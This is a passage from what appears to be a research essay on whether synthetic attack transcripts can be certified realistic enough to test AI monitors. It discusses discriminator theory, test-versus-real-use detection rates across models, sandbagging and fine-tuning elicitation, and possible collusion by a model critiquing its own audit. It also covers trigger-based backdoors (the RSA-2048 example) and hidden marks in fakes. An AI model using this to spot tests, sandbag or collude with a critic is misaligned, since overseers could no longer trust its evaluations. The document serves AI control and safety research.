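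Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to adversarial training in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. They assume that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. Under this assumption, for a broad family of target distributions, some simple generator networks produce output that is far from the target but fools every discriminator of practical size, meaning one whose size, depth and maximum steepness of score grow no faster than a polynomial.

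More data or better training wouldn't solve this problem, because the result holds even when the discriminators have unlimited examples and are much larger than the generator. Chen and colleagues built one such generator from a design by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. A discriminator they trained with standard methods couldn't distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

They also showed that it would be hard to prove that a generator fools even a restricted class of discriminators. Suppose someone constructed a generator whose output was somewhat longer than its seed, and proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that small, shallow networks couldn't tell the output from random numbers. That proof would also settle long-standing questions about the power of shallow circuits. The theorem concerns random numbers, not transcripts, but transcripts are unlikely to be easier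 to reason about, so a certificate of realism will probably have to rest on measurements and assumptions rather than a mathematical proof.

A difference like this can't affect the catch rate, because the monitor can't detect it either. The dangerous differences are those the monitor can detect but the overseers' discriminator can't, because the monitor is larger or has information the discriminator lacks, such as the checksum key.

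*Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2008) shows that for any class of discriminators and any margin ε, some simulator fools the whole class to within ε, however complicated the real function is. The simulator's complexity relative to the discriminators grows only as a power of 1/ε.

One of their proofs resembles the adversarial loop. It starts with a crude simulator, finds a discriminator in the class that detects a difference, and uses that discriminator to correct the simulator. Each correction makes a minimum amount of progress, so about 1/ε² corrections are needed. The finished simulator contains every correction, which avoids the forgetting that can occur in a real loop.

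Simulating a distribution takes more computation when the real records are far from random. The computation required grows in proportion to a power of 2ᵏ, where k is the number of bits by which the records fall short of full randomness. For example, a thousand characters of text take up 8,000 bits, but if each character carries only about one bit of information, k is around 7,000.

The theorem also works from other starting points, including a language model. Suppose no transcript is more than 1,000 times as likely in real use as it is in the model's output. A simulator can then draft transcripts with the model and keep about one in 1,000. The margin ε must shrink by the same factor, so a gap of at most 0.1 requires an ε of 0.0001 and roughly 100 million corrections. That is the worst case, and a loop that starts from a good model may need far fewer. Still, the theorem gives only weak reason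 to expect a loop of practical length to succeed.

The simulator in this theorem is larger than the discriminators it fools, and Trevisan and colleagues show that a generator of fixed size can't always fool larger ones. For any limit on the generator's size, there is a somewhat larger function that outputs 1 on about half of the records from any sufficiently random generator within the limit. Suppose the real records are exactly those for which this function outputs 1. Used as a discriminator, it accepts every real record and rejects about half of the fakes, so it is right about 75% of the time on an even mix, however the generator was trained. A monitor larger than the generator could therefore have an advantage that training can't remove.

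In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) avoid that limit by fixing the real function first and choosing the simulator's size afterwards. If a much larger discriminator can still detect a difference, they enlarge the simulator to include that discriminator and try again. Each enlargement makes some minimum progress, so only a limited number are possible. Eventually they reach a size s at which the simulator fools discriminators as large as sᵏ, for any k chosen in advance.

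So a weaker system can sometimes fool a much stronger one. However, overseers can't use the theorem to choose a discriminator, because it doesn't identify the right size and the range it guarantees is far too wide. For a margin of 0.1 and discriminators of size s¹⁰⁰, the range extends up to the record's length raised to the power 10³⁰⁰.

### A certificate covers a class of observers

All these results depend on which observers one has in mind, so a certificate has to name them. For a class C, let

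d_C = the largest difference, for any observer in C, between its probability of flagging a real attack and its probability of flagging a synthetic one.

The earlier limit on the catch rate still holds with d_C in place of the full TV, as long as C contains the monitor's rule for flagging attacks. Overseers therefore need evidence that d_C is small and a separate reason to think C contains that rule. A score from a small discriminator provides at most the evidence that d_C is small.

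The second part is sometimes easy to argue. Arora and colleagues point out that if the human visual system is comparable to a network of moderate size, fooling networks of that size is enough to make images look realistic to people. This certificate would be useful to someone selling pictures, but it wouldn't cover a monitor that reads raw pixels or exact timings, because such a monitor is outside that class of networks.

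A class can also correspond to a set of groups. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) notes that Trevisan and colleagues' condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a requirement from research on fair predictions. A multiaccurate predictor is right on average within each of many groups chosen in advance. By analogy, a certificate might cover sessions with typos, sessions about billing and sessions longer than 50 messages, but it would give no guarantee about a group that only a more capable model could identify.

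The observer's knowledge of the generator matters too. Dwork and Tankala describe four levels of such knowledge. At the lowest, the observer sees only the record and its outcome. At the second, it also sees the probability the simulator assigned to the outcome. At the third, it can query the simulator a limited number of times, and at the fourth, it can read the simulator's code. A monitor built on the same base model as the generator would be above the lowest level, because it could estimate how likely the generator was to write a given line. A discriminator from another model family might not be able to estimate this, even if it were equally large.

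A monitor that has read 500 synthetic attacks may recognise patterns that it couldn't before. If overseers want a certificate to last, the observer class C has to include observers that have stored earlier examples. The simple limit for batches still applies to these observers, so m independent transcripts from one source can raise the gap to at most m times its value for one transcript.

### Evidence that is easier to check than to produce

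Some evidence that a transcript is real might be impossible for any generator to imitate. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on making models behave acceptably in every situation, discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but no known method makes it practical for a conventional computer to find them from the product.

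A model could behave well until it reads the two primes, and badly afterwards. A tester searching for inputs that cause bad behavior would find none, even if they understood exactly how the model works, because they would have to factor the number first. If someone later publishes the primes, the model may encounter them in real use. The essay extends this argument to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy.

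A monitor could treat such evidence as proof that a transcript is real. An example is a payment record with a valid digital signature from a bank. The monitor can check the signature with the bank's public key, but only the bank can produce the signature.

The essay also mentions the date, which is a strong clue to whether a model is still in training if much of its training data is web text. But overseers can put any date in a synthetic transcript. Facts nobody could have known in advance, such as next year's share prices, would be harder to fake, but a monitor without access to current information couldn't check them. Evidence separates real transcripts from fakes only if the generator can't produce it and the monitor can verify it.

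The harm also depends on how often real attacks contain the evidence. If 5% of them include a signature that the generator can't forge, and the rest match the synthetic attacks perfectly, the monitor's catch rate is at most 5 percentage points lower on real attacks than in the test. A gap that small is a serious problem only for overseers who have to rule out even one missed attack, which is the standard in Christiano's example.

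What counts as unforgeable can change. Elon Musk has said he heard from several people that an AI laboratory might have broken RSA-2048, though no laboratory has demonstrated this publicly, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. If overseers could break RSA-2048, they could include the prime factors in their synthetic transcripts.

Something can also be easy to produce but hard to check. jessicat (2016) explains in *Informed oversight* that a checker may be unable to judge a weaker model's work. Suppose the weaker model can write either a random string or the result of running a secret phrase through a one-way function, such as SHA-256. Both look random to a checker that doesn't know the phrase. Pictures of cats with and without a hidden message are similarly hard to tell apart.

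A generator could therefore leave a mark in its fakes that the discriminator can't find but an observer with the secret can. An ordinary generator has no reason to do this, but one that shared the monitor's goals might. jessicat discusses letting the checker see the weaker model's reasoning, which requires some understanding of how that model thinks.

Christiano's reply to the argument from unforgeable evidence, one of several, is to describe the situation instead of producing it. He calls such a description a pseudo-input, and an example might be "a transcript that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Overseers would then estimate how the model would behave on such an input. They could do this without knowing the factors, but they would need a way to inspect the model and predict its behavior.

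That requirement is hard to meet. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, interpretability methods did not reliably detect unstated evaluation awareness, even though the cues were conspicuous. A model could also check for the evidence in a way that is hard to recognise from its internals.

Simpler replies work for much of the evidence in a company's own records. The overseers can often easily produce evidence that an outsider can't forge. For example, the company has the keys to its own logging software, so they can compute a valid checksum for any synthetic transcript. If they edit a real session, any signature that doesn't cover the edited part remains genuine. They can also remove signatures, hashes and tokens from everything the monitor reads, both in tests and in real use. This may hide information the monitor needs, such as the hash of a tampered package, but a conventional program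 could check those hashes first.

### What overseers know that the monitor doesn't

A weaker discriminator can also partly compensate with better information. It trains on labelled transcripts, while the monitor has to judge unlabelled records. Suppose the developer writes entirely in lower case in 60% of fakes and 50% of real sessions. With 1,000 transcripts of each kind, overseers would easily detect the difference. A monitor that reads one transcript lacks this information. If it guessed at random whether lower case indicates a fake or a real session, its average accuracy would be 50%.

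Overseers also have the generator, so they can produce as many synthetic transcripts as they need. If they have its weights, they can calculate the exact probability q(x) that it would write a given transcript x. The best discriminator depends only on the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in real use. Overseers don't know p(x), and for attacks they have hardly any data from which to estimate it.

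Tools can compensate for some of a discriminator's limits. A short script can check every reported file length, recompute checksums when the key is available, and look up package hashes in a public registry. A small model that can run such scripts might detect flaws that a much larger model would miss by reading alone. Scripts are also easy to inspect, so using them doesn't make the discriminator much harder to trust, but they only detect flaws that someone thought to check for.

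Ensembles help if their members use different clues. Suppose five discriminators each rely on a separate clue and are right 55% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is then right about 59% of the time. But if none of the five uses file lengths, the vote doesn't either. Averaging their scores is less useful because, by Zhang and colleagues' formula, the gap of the average can't exceed the largest gap of any member.

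Without the key, more labels, samples and discriminators would not reveal the checksum, and the score would stay at 50%. The overseers' advantages help with patterns that training can find, but not with patterns that depend on outside knowledge or an infeasible search.

The monitor may also gain some of the same advantages. If synthetic attacks from earlier tests end up in its training data, labelled as tests, it can learn whether each clue indicates a real or a synthetic attack. Overseers would have to keep synthetic transcripts out of that data. They should also be careful about telling the monitor afterwards which attacks were synthetic, since this also gives it labels.

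The theorems also show only what can happen, not what usually happens. Chen and colleagues built their generators from cryptographic functions to fool discriminators. A generator that learns to imitate transcripts is unlikely to become a pseudorandom generator by accident. Trevisan and colleagues chose the real records in their counterexample to defeat every generator below a certain size. Most differences between real and synthetic coding sessions are probably more ordinary, such as implausible requests or timings that are too neat.

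This reply is weaker for coding sessions than for chats, because software projects often contain hashes, signed tokens and compressed files, some of which are designed to be hard to forge. A discriminator that treats every such string as noise could miss the clearest evidence of whether the transcript is real.

### When a weaker verdict is enough

A weaker discriminator's verdict can be enough if the monitor sees no more information than the discriminator does. Overseers could give the monitor only the code edits, in a standard format, without timings, hashes or the developer's messages. A more capable model would then have fewer differences to find, and the discriminator might already detect most of them. The same restriction has to apply in real use, or the test would measure a different monitor. The restriction would probably make the monitor worse at catching attacks. In the invoice example,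 the closing message mentions only the due dates, and a monitor that couldn't read it would miss a sign that the agent was hiding the other edit.

The verdict could also be enough if the monitor's rule is close to a simple combination of small tests. Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a combination matches a stronger test to within e on every input, and its weights add up to r, the stronger test's gap is at most

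2e + r × (largest gap of any small test).

If the combination matches the monitor's suspicion score to within 0.02, its weights add up to 4, and no small test shows a gap above 0.01, then the monitor's gap, which is the difference in its average score, is at most 0.08. The same limit applies to the difference in its catch rate if the score is the probability that the monitor flags the transcript.

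Overseers could partly check this condition by training a combination of small models to predict the monitor's scores. They can measure the prediction errors directly on synthetic attacks and harmless sessions, but they have no data on real attacks. If the monitor behaved differently on real attacks, the condition would fail and this check would not detect it.

In either case, the overseers need some assurance that training has found the differences their discriminator could detect. They can test this by planting known flaws. For example, they could take real sessions, give 10% of them two different lengths for the same file, and train a fresh discriminator to tell the altered set from an untouched one. The best possible accuracy is 55%. If the discriminator stays at 50% on a large enough test set, its verdict on synthetic attacks is weak evidence about flaws of that kind. If it reaches 55%,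 it can find this flaw at this rate, though it may still miss others.

Overseers might also train discriminators of increasing size and see whether their accuracy levels off. If repeatedly doubling the size didn't improve accuracy, that would be some evidence that an even larger model wouldn't do much better by reading more closely. But it wouldn't rule out a difference between real and synthetic attacks that can only be detected with secret information. In the checksum example, every discriminator without the key would score 50%, whatever its size.

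## How far apart are weak and strong judges in practice?

The gap can be large, even between two models of the same generation. With position balanced, audits fooled Sonnet 4.5 in 28% to 45% of Menon's comparisons, but fooled Opus 4.5 in only 4.4% to 7%. Suppose synthetic attacks were exactly this realistic, and the overseers assumed Sonnet 4.5 was the best possible observer. The 45% rate would then imply a total variation distance (TV) of at most 0.10, so a 90% catch rate in the test would guarantee at least 80% in use. But the 7% rate with Opus 4.5 implies a TV of at least 0.63, which lowers the guarantee to at most 27%.

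A technique that works on one judge may also have no effect on another. Using real prompts, tools and code made Kissane and colleagues' bug-fixing audits much more convincing to Sonnet 4.5. When Menon tried the same technique with Opus 4.5 as the judge, the audits won none of 50 pilot comparisons, even when they were shown second, the position Opus 4.5 favours. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Menon's scenarios were more alarming than a failing software test.

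### Small, medium and large models

Anthropic offers its models in three sizes, from smallest to largest Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured win rates with all three. The table shows their results for ordinary Petri audits and re-created harmless coding sessions, without any of their techniques for adding realism. Version numbers are in brackets.

| Synthetic transcripts | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
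|---|---|---|---|
| Menon's audits | not tested | 28–45% (4.5) | 4.4–7% (4.5) |
| Ordinary Petri audits | 66% (4.5) | 12% (4.6) | 3% (4.7) |
| Re-created harmless sessions | 46.9% (4.5) | 31.3% (4.6) | 21.8% (4.7), 14.1% (4.8) |

Haiku 4.5 found the Petri audits more realistic than the real transcripts, so reversing its answers would give an accuracy of 66%. Accuracy was 88% for Sonnet 4.6 and 97% for Opus 4.7.

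In the last two rows, each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts changed along with the judge. Opus 4.7 may object sooner than Haiku 4.5 or steer the scenario differently, and either could affect the judge's verdict. Part of the fall from 66% to 3% may therefore come from differences in the transcripts rather than in the judges' skill.

It is cleaner to give every judge the same transcripts. Kissane and colleagues did this when they scored their bug-fixing audits with Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one scenario they also varied the audited model, running ten audits each of Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 and having both models judge all twenty. The two judges differed dramatically in how well they spotted the audits, but it made no notable difference which model was audited. With ten audits of each model, a moderate effect could have been missed, but probably not one large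 enough to explain a fall from 66% to 3%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also swapped judges, having GPT-5.5 score the coding audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 score those of GPT-5.5. The win rates and the ranking of individual techniques changed, but with either judge, combining real agent software for the target with refinement of the auditor's steps worked best. Overseers may therefore be able to trust another judge's choice of the best method more than its estimate of how realistic the result is.

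In the same experiments, keeping up with a better judge took much more effort. Eleven rounds of critique at every step raised the win rate with Opus 4.7 as the judge from 3% to 11%, about the same as ordinary audits achieved with Sonnet 4.6.

Souly and colleagues found much smaller differences. Their best judge on ordinary tasks was the preview of Opus 4.5, with 62% accuracy. On sabotage scenarios, that preview beat Sonnet 4.5 by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings and did about as well in the rest. In Menon's comparisons, nearly the same two models were at least 21 points apart.

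This is probably because both judges found the sabotage scenarios easy to recognise as fake. Two judges can differ a lot only on fakes of middling quality, which one recognises and the other doesn't. When two judges agree, overseers still need to check whether their scores are high or low, because judges also agree when neither can see anything wrong.

### Asking the same judge a different question

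Some of the gap between judges comes from how researchers set up the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was shown transcripts in pairs, it missed many of Menon's audits, although its ratings of single transcripts had separated them all from the real ones. If a weak judge finds no difference between synthetic and real transcripts, overseers should therefore try other setups before concluding that it can't detect one.

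The wording of the question can matter as much as the format. In the EvalDetectBench experiments, Li and colleagues asked each judge several questions about the same transcripts. For transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 gave a probability of 0.00 to 0.05 that they came from a test when asked about the motivation behind them, and more than 0.89 when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a realistic accounting task has a practical purpose even if somebody put it in a benchmark. But to recognise tests, a monitor would use whichever question worked.

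Strong judges also weigh clues differently from one another. On GDPval, GPT-5.4 more often discounted signs of an evaluation and relied on the structure of the task, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive. Ahlqvist and colleagues removed the system prompts, tool definitions and automatic reminders from audits run in real agent software. For most targets, the audits still looked more realistic than ordinary ones, but with Gemini 3.5 Flash the advantage disappeared, so that judge had apparently been relying on the software's own text. The order in which a file listed the conversation, system prompt and tools also changed the win rates, especially with Opus 4.7.

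Better questions don't always make a weak judge useful. To choose judges for stated evaluation awareness, Ahlqvist and colleagues compared models' scores with one annotator's ratings of 65 transcripts. Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings when it scored about forty qualities at once, and 0.82 when it scored only this one. For GPT-5.4, the same change raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.25, which was still too low to be useful. The annotator had read the judges' explanations before rating, which may have favored the more articulate models. Even so, GPT-5.4, the older model, usually got the task wrong, though it only required noticing what the text said about being tested.

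### When a small discriminator beats a general one

Training can make up for much of the disadvantage of a small model, as it did for the discriminator behind UserLM-2.0. Gul and colleagues argue that naturalness is a property of a whole body of conversations, and that a judge can hardly infer it from instructions and a few examples.

They also measured the finished simulators with three discriminators:

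- A specialised discriminator, which they trained from scratch to recognise one simulator. This is a fresh discriminator.
- A general discriminator of the same design and size, which they trained on conversations from all the simulators in the study.
- Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which had no training on these simulators and read only about the first hundred words of the user's messages.

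Each judge scores how human the text looks from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores for real users and for several versions of the simulator.

| Conversations | Specialised | General | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Simulator before reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Trained without the naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| UserLM-2.0, trained with every reward | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
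| Trained without rewards for coverage and ending | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the simulator's human-likeness score on Pangram from 50.7 to 59.2, but its score on the specialised discriminator fell from 25.3 to 9.4. Overseers who tracked progress with Pangram alone would have concluded that the fakes were becoming more realistic, even as they became easier for a trained discriminator to recognise.

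That fall came from training the simulator to complete its tasks, not from the adversarial reward, because the score dropped even further, to 6.6, without the reward. The reward repaired the faults that Pangram detects much more than those the specialised discriminator detects, adding 24.8 points to Pangram's score but only 2.8 to the specialised discriminator's. Pangram probably responds to the polished style of AI assistants, which the simulator learned to avoid. The specialised discriminator could learn this simulator's own habits. For example, UserLM-2.0 used a median of 59 words for each part of the goal it conveyed, while real users used 34.

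The last row is the most worrying for a certificate. Pangram gave those conversations 78.8, close to the 85.1 it gave real users, but the specialised discriminator identified almost all of them as simulated. It may have relied partly on how rarely this simulator ended its conversations, which Pangram could not detect.

These scores also give a lower bound on the TV, because two distributions' average scores can't differ by more than the TV between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's average scores for UserLM-2.0 and real users differ by 0.26, and the specialised discriminator's differ by 0.87. If synthetic attacks were as realistic as UserLM-2.0's simulated users and Pangram were the best possible observer, a 90% catch rate in the test might guarantee 64% in use. The specialised discriminator's larger gap means the guarantee is at most about 3%. The 96.4 for real users is an average over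 the discriminators for all the simulators, so the figure for UserLM-2.0's own discriminator may be lower. Even if it were 80, the guarantee would be at most about 19%.

The specialised and general discriminators had the same number of parameters, so the gap between their scores for UserLM-2.0, 9.4 and 36.1, came from their training data. A monitor that hasn't been trained on the overseers' synthetic attacks is in a position like Pangram's. After training on a few thousand labelled examples, even a modest monitor might do as well as the specialised discriminator, so a certificate has to cover observers trained on earlier fakes.

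### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

With a reliable law relating detection to model size, overseers could calculate how much better a larger monitor would be. Needham and colleagues' 2025 measurements can't establish such a law because companies don't publish the sizes of models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later researchers used open-weight models, whose sizes are known.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report such a law in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied a test and on prompts that implied real use, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They measured how well positions along that direction separated 400 new prompts, using the area under the curve (AUC), and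 kept the best layer. The distance of the AUC from 0.5 grew with model size roughly as a power law.

There are reasons to doubt this trend. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow it, because of unusual patterns across layers and earlier reports that Qwen had been trained on benchmark data. Yet the largest Gemma 3 model, which they kept, peaked in almost the same early layer as the largest Qwen. Choosing each model's best layer also slightly favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from. With 400 prompts, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.03.

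Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and found no general law:

| Family | AUC from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion) | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) | 0.873, 0.694 |

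A model with only a billion parameters had the highest value. Results followed model size no more smoothly when the models were asked directly. Gemma 2's smallest model classified 77.0% of the prompts correctly and its largest only 50.7%. Manek also tested whether the models had memorised the prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

Both studies tested only models smaller than a frontier monitor, and neither had models compare long transcripts. Together they show that parameter count is a poor guide to how well small models judge, but they don't show whether this holds for larger models. The strong judges in the earlier comparisons differed from the weak ones in training as well as size.

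Small models' activations may also contain information that their answers don't reveal. A classifier on the smallest Llama's activations reached an AUC of 0.873, but when prompted, the model was right only 50.8% of the time, and 40% of its answers were unusable. Overseers might therefore get a better discriminator from a trusted model by training a classifier on its activations than by prompting it. The 0.873 comes from the layer that happened to do best, so they would need to choose the layer on one set of transcripts and test it on another.

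Evidence from the newest large models comes mostly from system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness of being evaluated than in earlier models. It also reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to separate evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Stated awareness and the ability to recognise evaluations can move in opposite directions, as they did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Overseers cannot use the trend in either one to predict how skilled the next model will be.

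### Predicting a stronger judge from two weaker ones

Suppose overseers trust Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and want to know how well Opus 4.8 would recognise their synthetic transcripts. They could estimate this by assuming that each new judge improves on the last by the same amount. Ahlqvist and colleagues' results include the stronger judges too, so we can check that assumption.

"The same amount" could mean at least three things. On the re-created sessions, the win rate fell from 46.9% with Haiku to 31.3% with Sonnet. That is a drop of 15.6 percentage points, or a multiplication by 0.67. In terms of odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), it is a multiplication by 0.52. If Opus 4.7 is one step beyond Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is two, the predictions are:

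| Assumption | Opus 4.7, Petri audits | Opus 4.7, harmless sessions | Opus 4.8, harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drop in points | below zero | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Same ratio of win rates | 2.2% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| Same ratio of odds | 0.9% | 19.0% | 10.8% |
| Measured | 3% | 21.8% | 14.1% |

The second assumption does remarkably well, but overseers would have to choose it before they knew the answer, and the theory gives them no reason to. Ratios of odds are at least as natural, since they can't produce a win rate above 100%. But the prediction they give depends on whether the overseers first reverse Haiku's answers on the Petri audits, which is a judgment call. Reversing them would raise Haiku's accuracy from 34% to 66% and the prediction for Opus 4.7 from 0.9% to 3.5%.

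Small errors in the measured win rates lead to large uncertainty in the guaranteed catch rate. Suppose each of the two measured win rates has a margin of error of 5 points and the errors are independent. The second assumption then predicts a win rate between about 8% and 24% for Opus 4.8 on harmless sessions. If no observer could do better than Opus 4.8, the TV could be between 0.31 and 0.84, and the real catch rate that a 90% test result could guarantee would be between 6% and 59%. Measuring Opus 4.8 directly would narrow this only to between 18% and 43%, since the same win rate is compatible with a range of TV values.

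The number of steps is also a guess. Counting Opus 4.8 as one step beyond Sonnet 4.6 would give 21%, and counting it as three would give 9%. An untrusted monitor from another company might not fit on this ladder.

Extrapolation also assumes that realism is a single scale that stronger judges measure more accurately. Ahlqvist and colleagues have evidence against this. With Opus 4.7 as judge, re-created sessions run in real agent software beat the original sessions 13.6% of the time, while ordinary Petri re-creations beat them 15.8% of the time. Yet in direct comparisons between the two kinds of fake, the judge chose those from the real software 59.2% of the time. The same reversal appeared within a single task in 13 of 250 task comparisons. Some of these may be noise, because in every one the judge's verdict on the Petri session changed when the order changed. But if judges compare different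 features in different pairs, a stronger judge may use a feature that weaker judges never used, and the weaker judges' scores can't predict that.

Detection scores may already have changed greatly in a way that no formula could have predicted from earlier results. Souly and colleagues reported near-chance scores on re-run coding tasks. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' later experiment, which used a different simulator, Opus 4.8 identified the fake in 86% of pairs when ordinary Petri had re-created the session, and in 71% when the session ran in real agent software.

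## Can the more capable model serve as the discriminator?

Weaker judges are a poor guide to a stronger one, so overseers might instead have the untrusted monitor label transcripts as real or synthetic. They know where each transcript came from, so they can score its labels without trusting it. If it labels 80% of a large sample correctly, which neither luck nor dishonesty could produce, it can tell the two kinds apart, and the total variation distance (TV) between them is at least 0.60.

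A score of 50% proves much less. The monitor may see no difference, the overseers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on what it can detect. A certificate of realism needs an upper bound on how well any observer in the stated class, including the monitor, can do.

Trying more prompts can raise the lower bound on a model's capability but can't establish an upper bound. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt at hand, and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an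 untried prompt might work.

How well a judge recognizes tests depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions about whether a transcript came from a test, then searched for the set of up to five that worked best for each judge. One question was in the best set for five of six judges, but GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on it. Giving every judge the same set lowered the area under the curve (AUC) by up to 0.08. A drop from 0.90 to 0.82 would reduce the overseers' lower bound on TV from 0.55 to 0.40. They might then believe that a 90% catch rate in the test could guarantee as much as 50% in use, when it could guarantee at most 35%.

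Like Ahlqvist and colleagues, Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as close to an upper bound on evaluation awareness. This is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but Li and colleagues point out that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models do. Overseers can't assume that an untrusted monitor will answer honestly.

### When the model criticises its own test

In critique refinement, copies of the tested model criticise the auditor's drafts and choose between them, so the method depends on that model's cooperation. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the model some influence over its own audit and creates an opening for collusion. They did not explore this risk, but they expect collusion by current and near-future models to be discoverable, and they saw no signs of models reasoning about it.

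The expectation is plausible for now, because today's models would probably have to work out such a plan in their written reasoning, where a reader could find it. But much of that reasoning was not visible in the transcripts, so the lack of signs is weak evidence. Sonnet 4.6's transcripts always contained readable reasoning, Opus 4.8's contained only summaries, and those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes contained neither. Models can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and they might decide how to respond without writing that down either.

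The critic has a large influence on the audits. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the critic in the ten-seed trial brought the audits back to their seeds, whereas replacing GPT-5.5 as the target or the selector made no difference. There is no reason to think GPT-5.5 intended the drift, but its criticisms helped remove the kind of pressure under which it had misbehaved, and a colluding critic would want the same result.

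The researchers noticed this because they had other models score how closely each audit followed its seed. Missing criticism would be harder to notice, because a flaw the critic never mentions stays in the transcript, and the realism win rate won't reveal it when the same model is the judge. Overseers could plant known flaws in some drafts, such as two different lengths for one file, and count how many the critic reports. They could also have a second model criticise the same drafts. Both checks can expose an unhelpful critic, but a critic that passes may still have left out a flaw that nobody else knew about.

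### Training a copy of the monitor

Fine-tuning can raise the lower bound further than prompting can. Overseers would train a copy of the monitor on transcripts labelled real or synthetic. They should not train the monitor they use, since that would teach it to recognise their synthetic attacks.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning brings out abilities that a model doesn't show. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models on correct answers without the password, and compared the results with the models' original performance with the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer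 carries less information and is easier to memorise.

A verdict of "real" or "synthetic" carries even less information, so overseers will probably need at least hundreds of labelled transcripts. But they can label every transcript correctly, even if no person could tell the two kinds apart. Evaluators of other abilities often lack this advantage. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on answers that were often wrong gave worse results no matter how many answers were used, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples.

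They can't supply the reasoning that leads to the label, though. Reinforcement learning may help because it only needs a reward for the right verdict. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, even simple forms of reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance, provided the model started from reasonably good examples.

Fine-tuning is the most widely adopted way to recover hidden capability, and a strong one, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). It also did best in a blind test by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. In that test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain benchmarks, and another team had to identify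 the underperforming models.

Before the second team could use training, it classified only one model correctly. New prompts misled the team because they improved some honest models more than they improved one of the underperforming models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the benchmark restored full performance in every underperforming model. The team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game, and it finished with two of five models classified correctly.

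This was difficult partly because fine-tuning also helped honest models. Two of them gained 10 percentage points on one benchmark each, so a gain didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A single example raised one underperforming model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

This ambiguity matters much less for a certificate, where overseers want to know the highest accuracy the monitor could reach. If fine-tuning teaches the copy something the monitor didn't know, overseers will overestimate what the monitor can detect and promise a catch rate that is too cautious, which is a tolerable error.

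Fine-tuning a copy of the monitor also has an advantage over training a discriminator from another model. If the monitor has memorised the real hashes of popular software packages, the copy has too, and training only has to teach it to use them.

### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

Overseers deciding whether to keep using the monitor do need to know whether it held back. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way to find out. The method trains only a small, randomly chosen share of the parameters that fine-tuning would normally change, on the idea that a model should need less change to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one.

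An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour in turn. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, false claims about running code reached 64% of their level under full fine-tuning, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. In a similar comparison, 5% of the parameters had to be trained for Gemma3-27b-it to express emotional distress, a known tendency of that model, but at least 25% for it to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.

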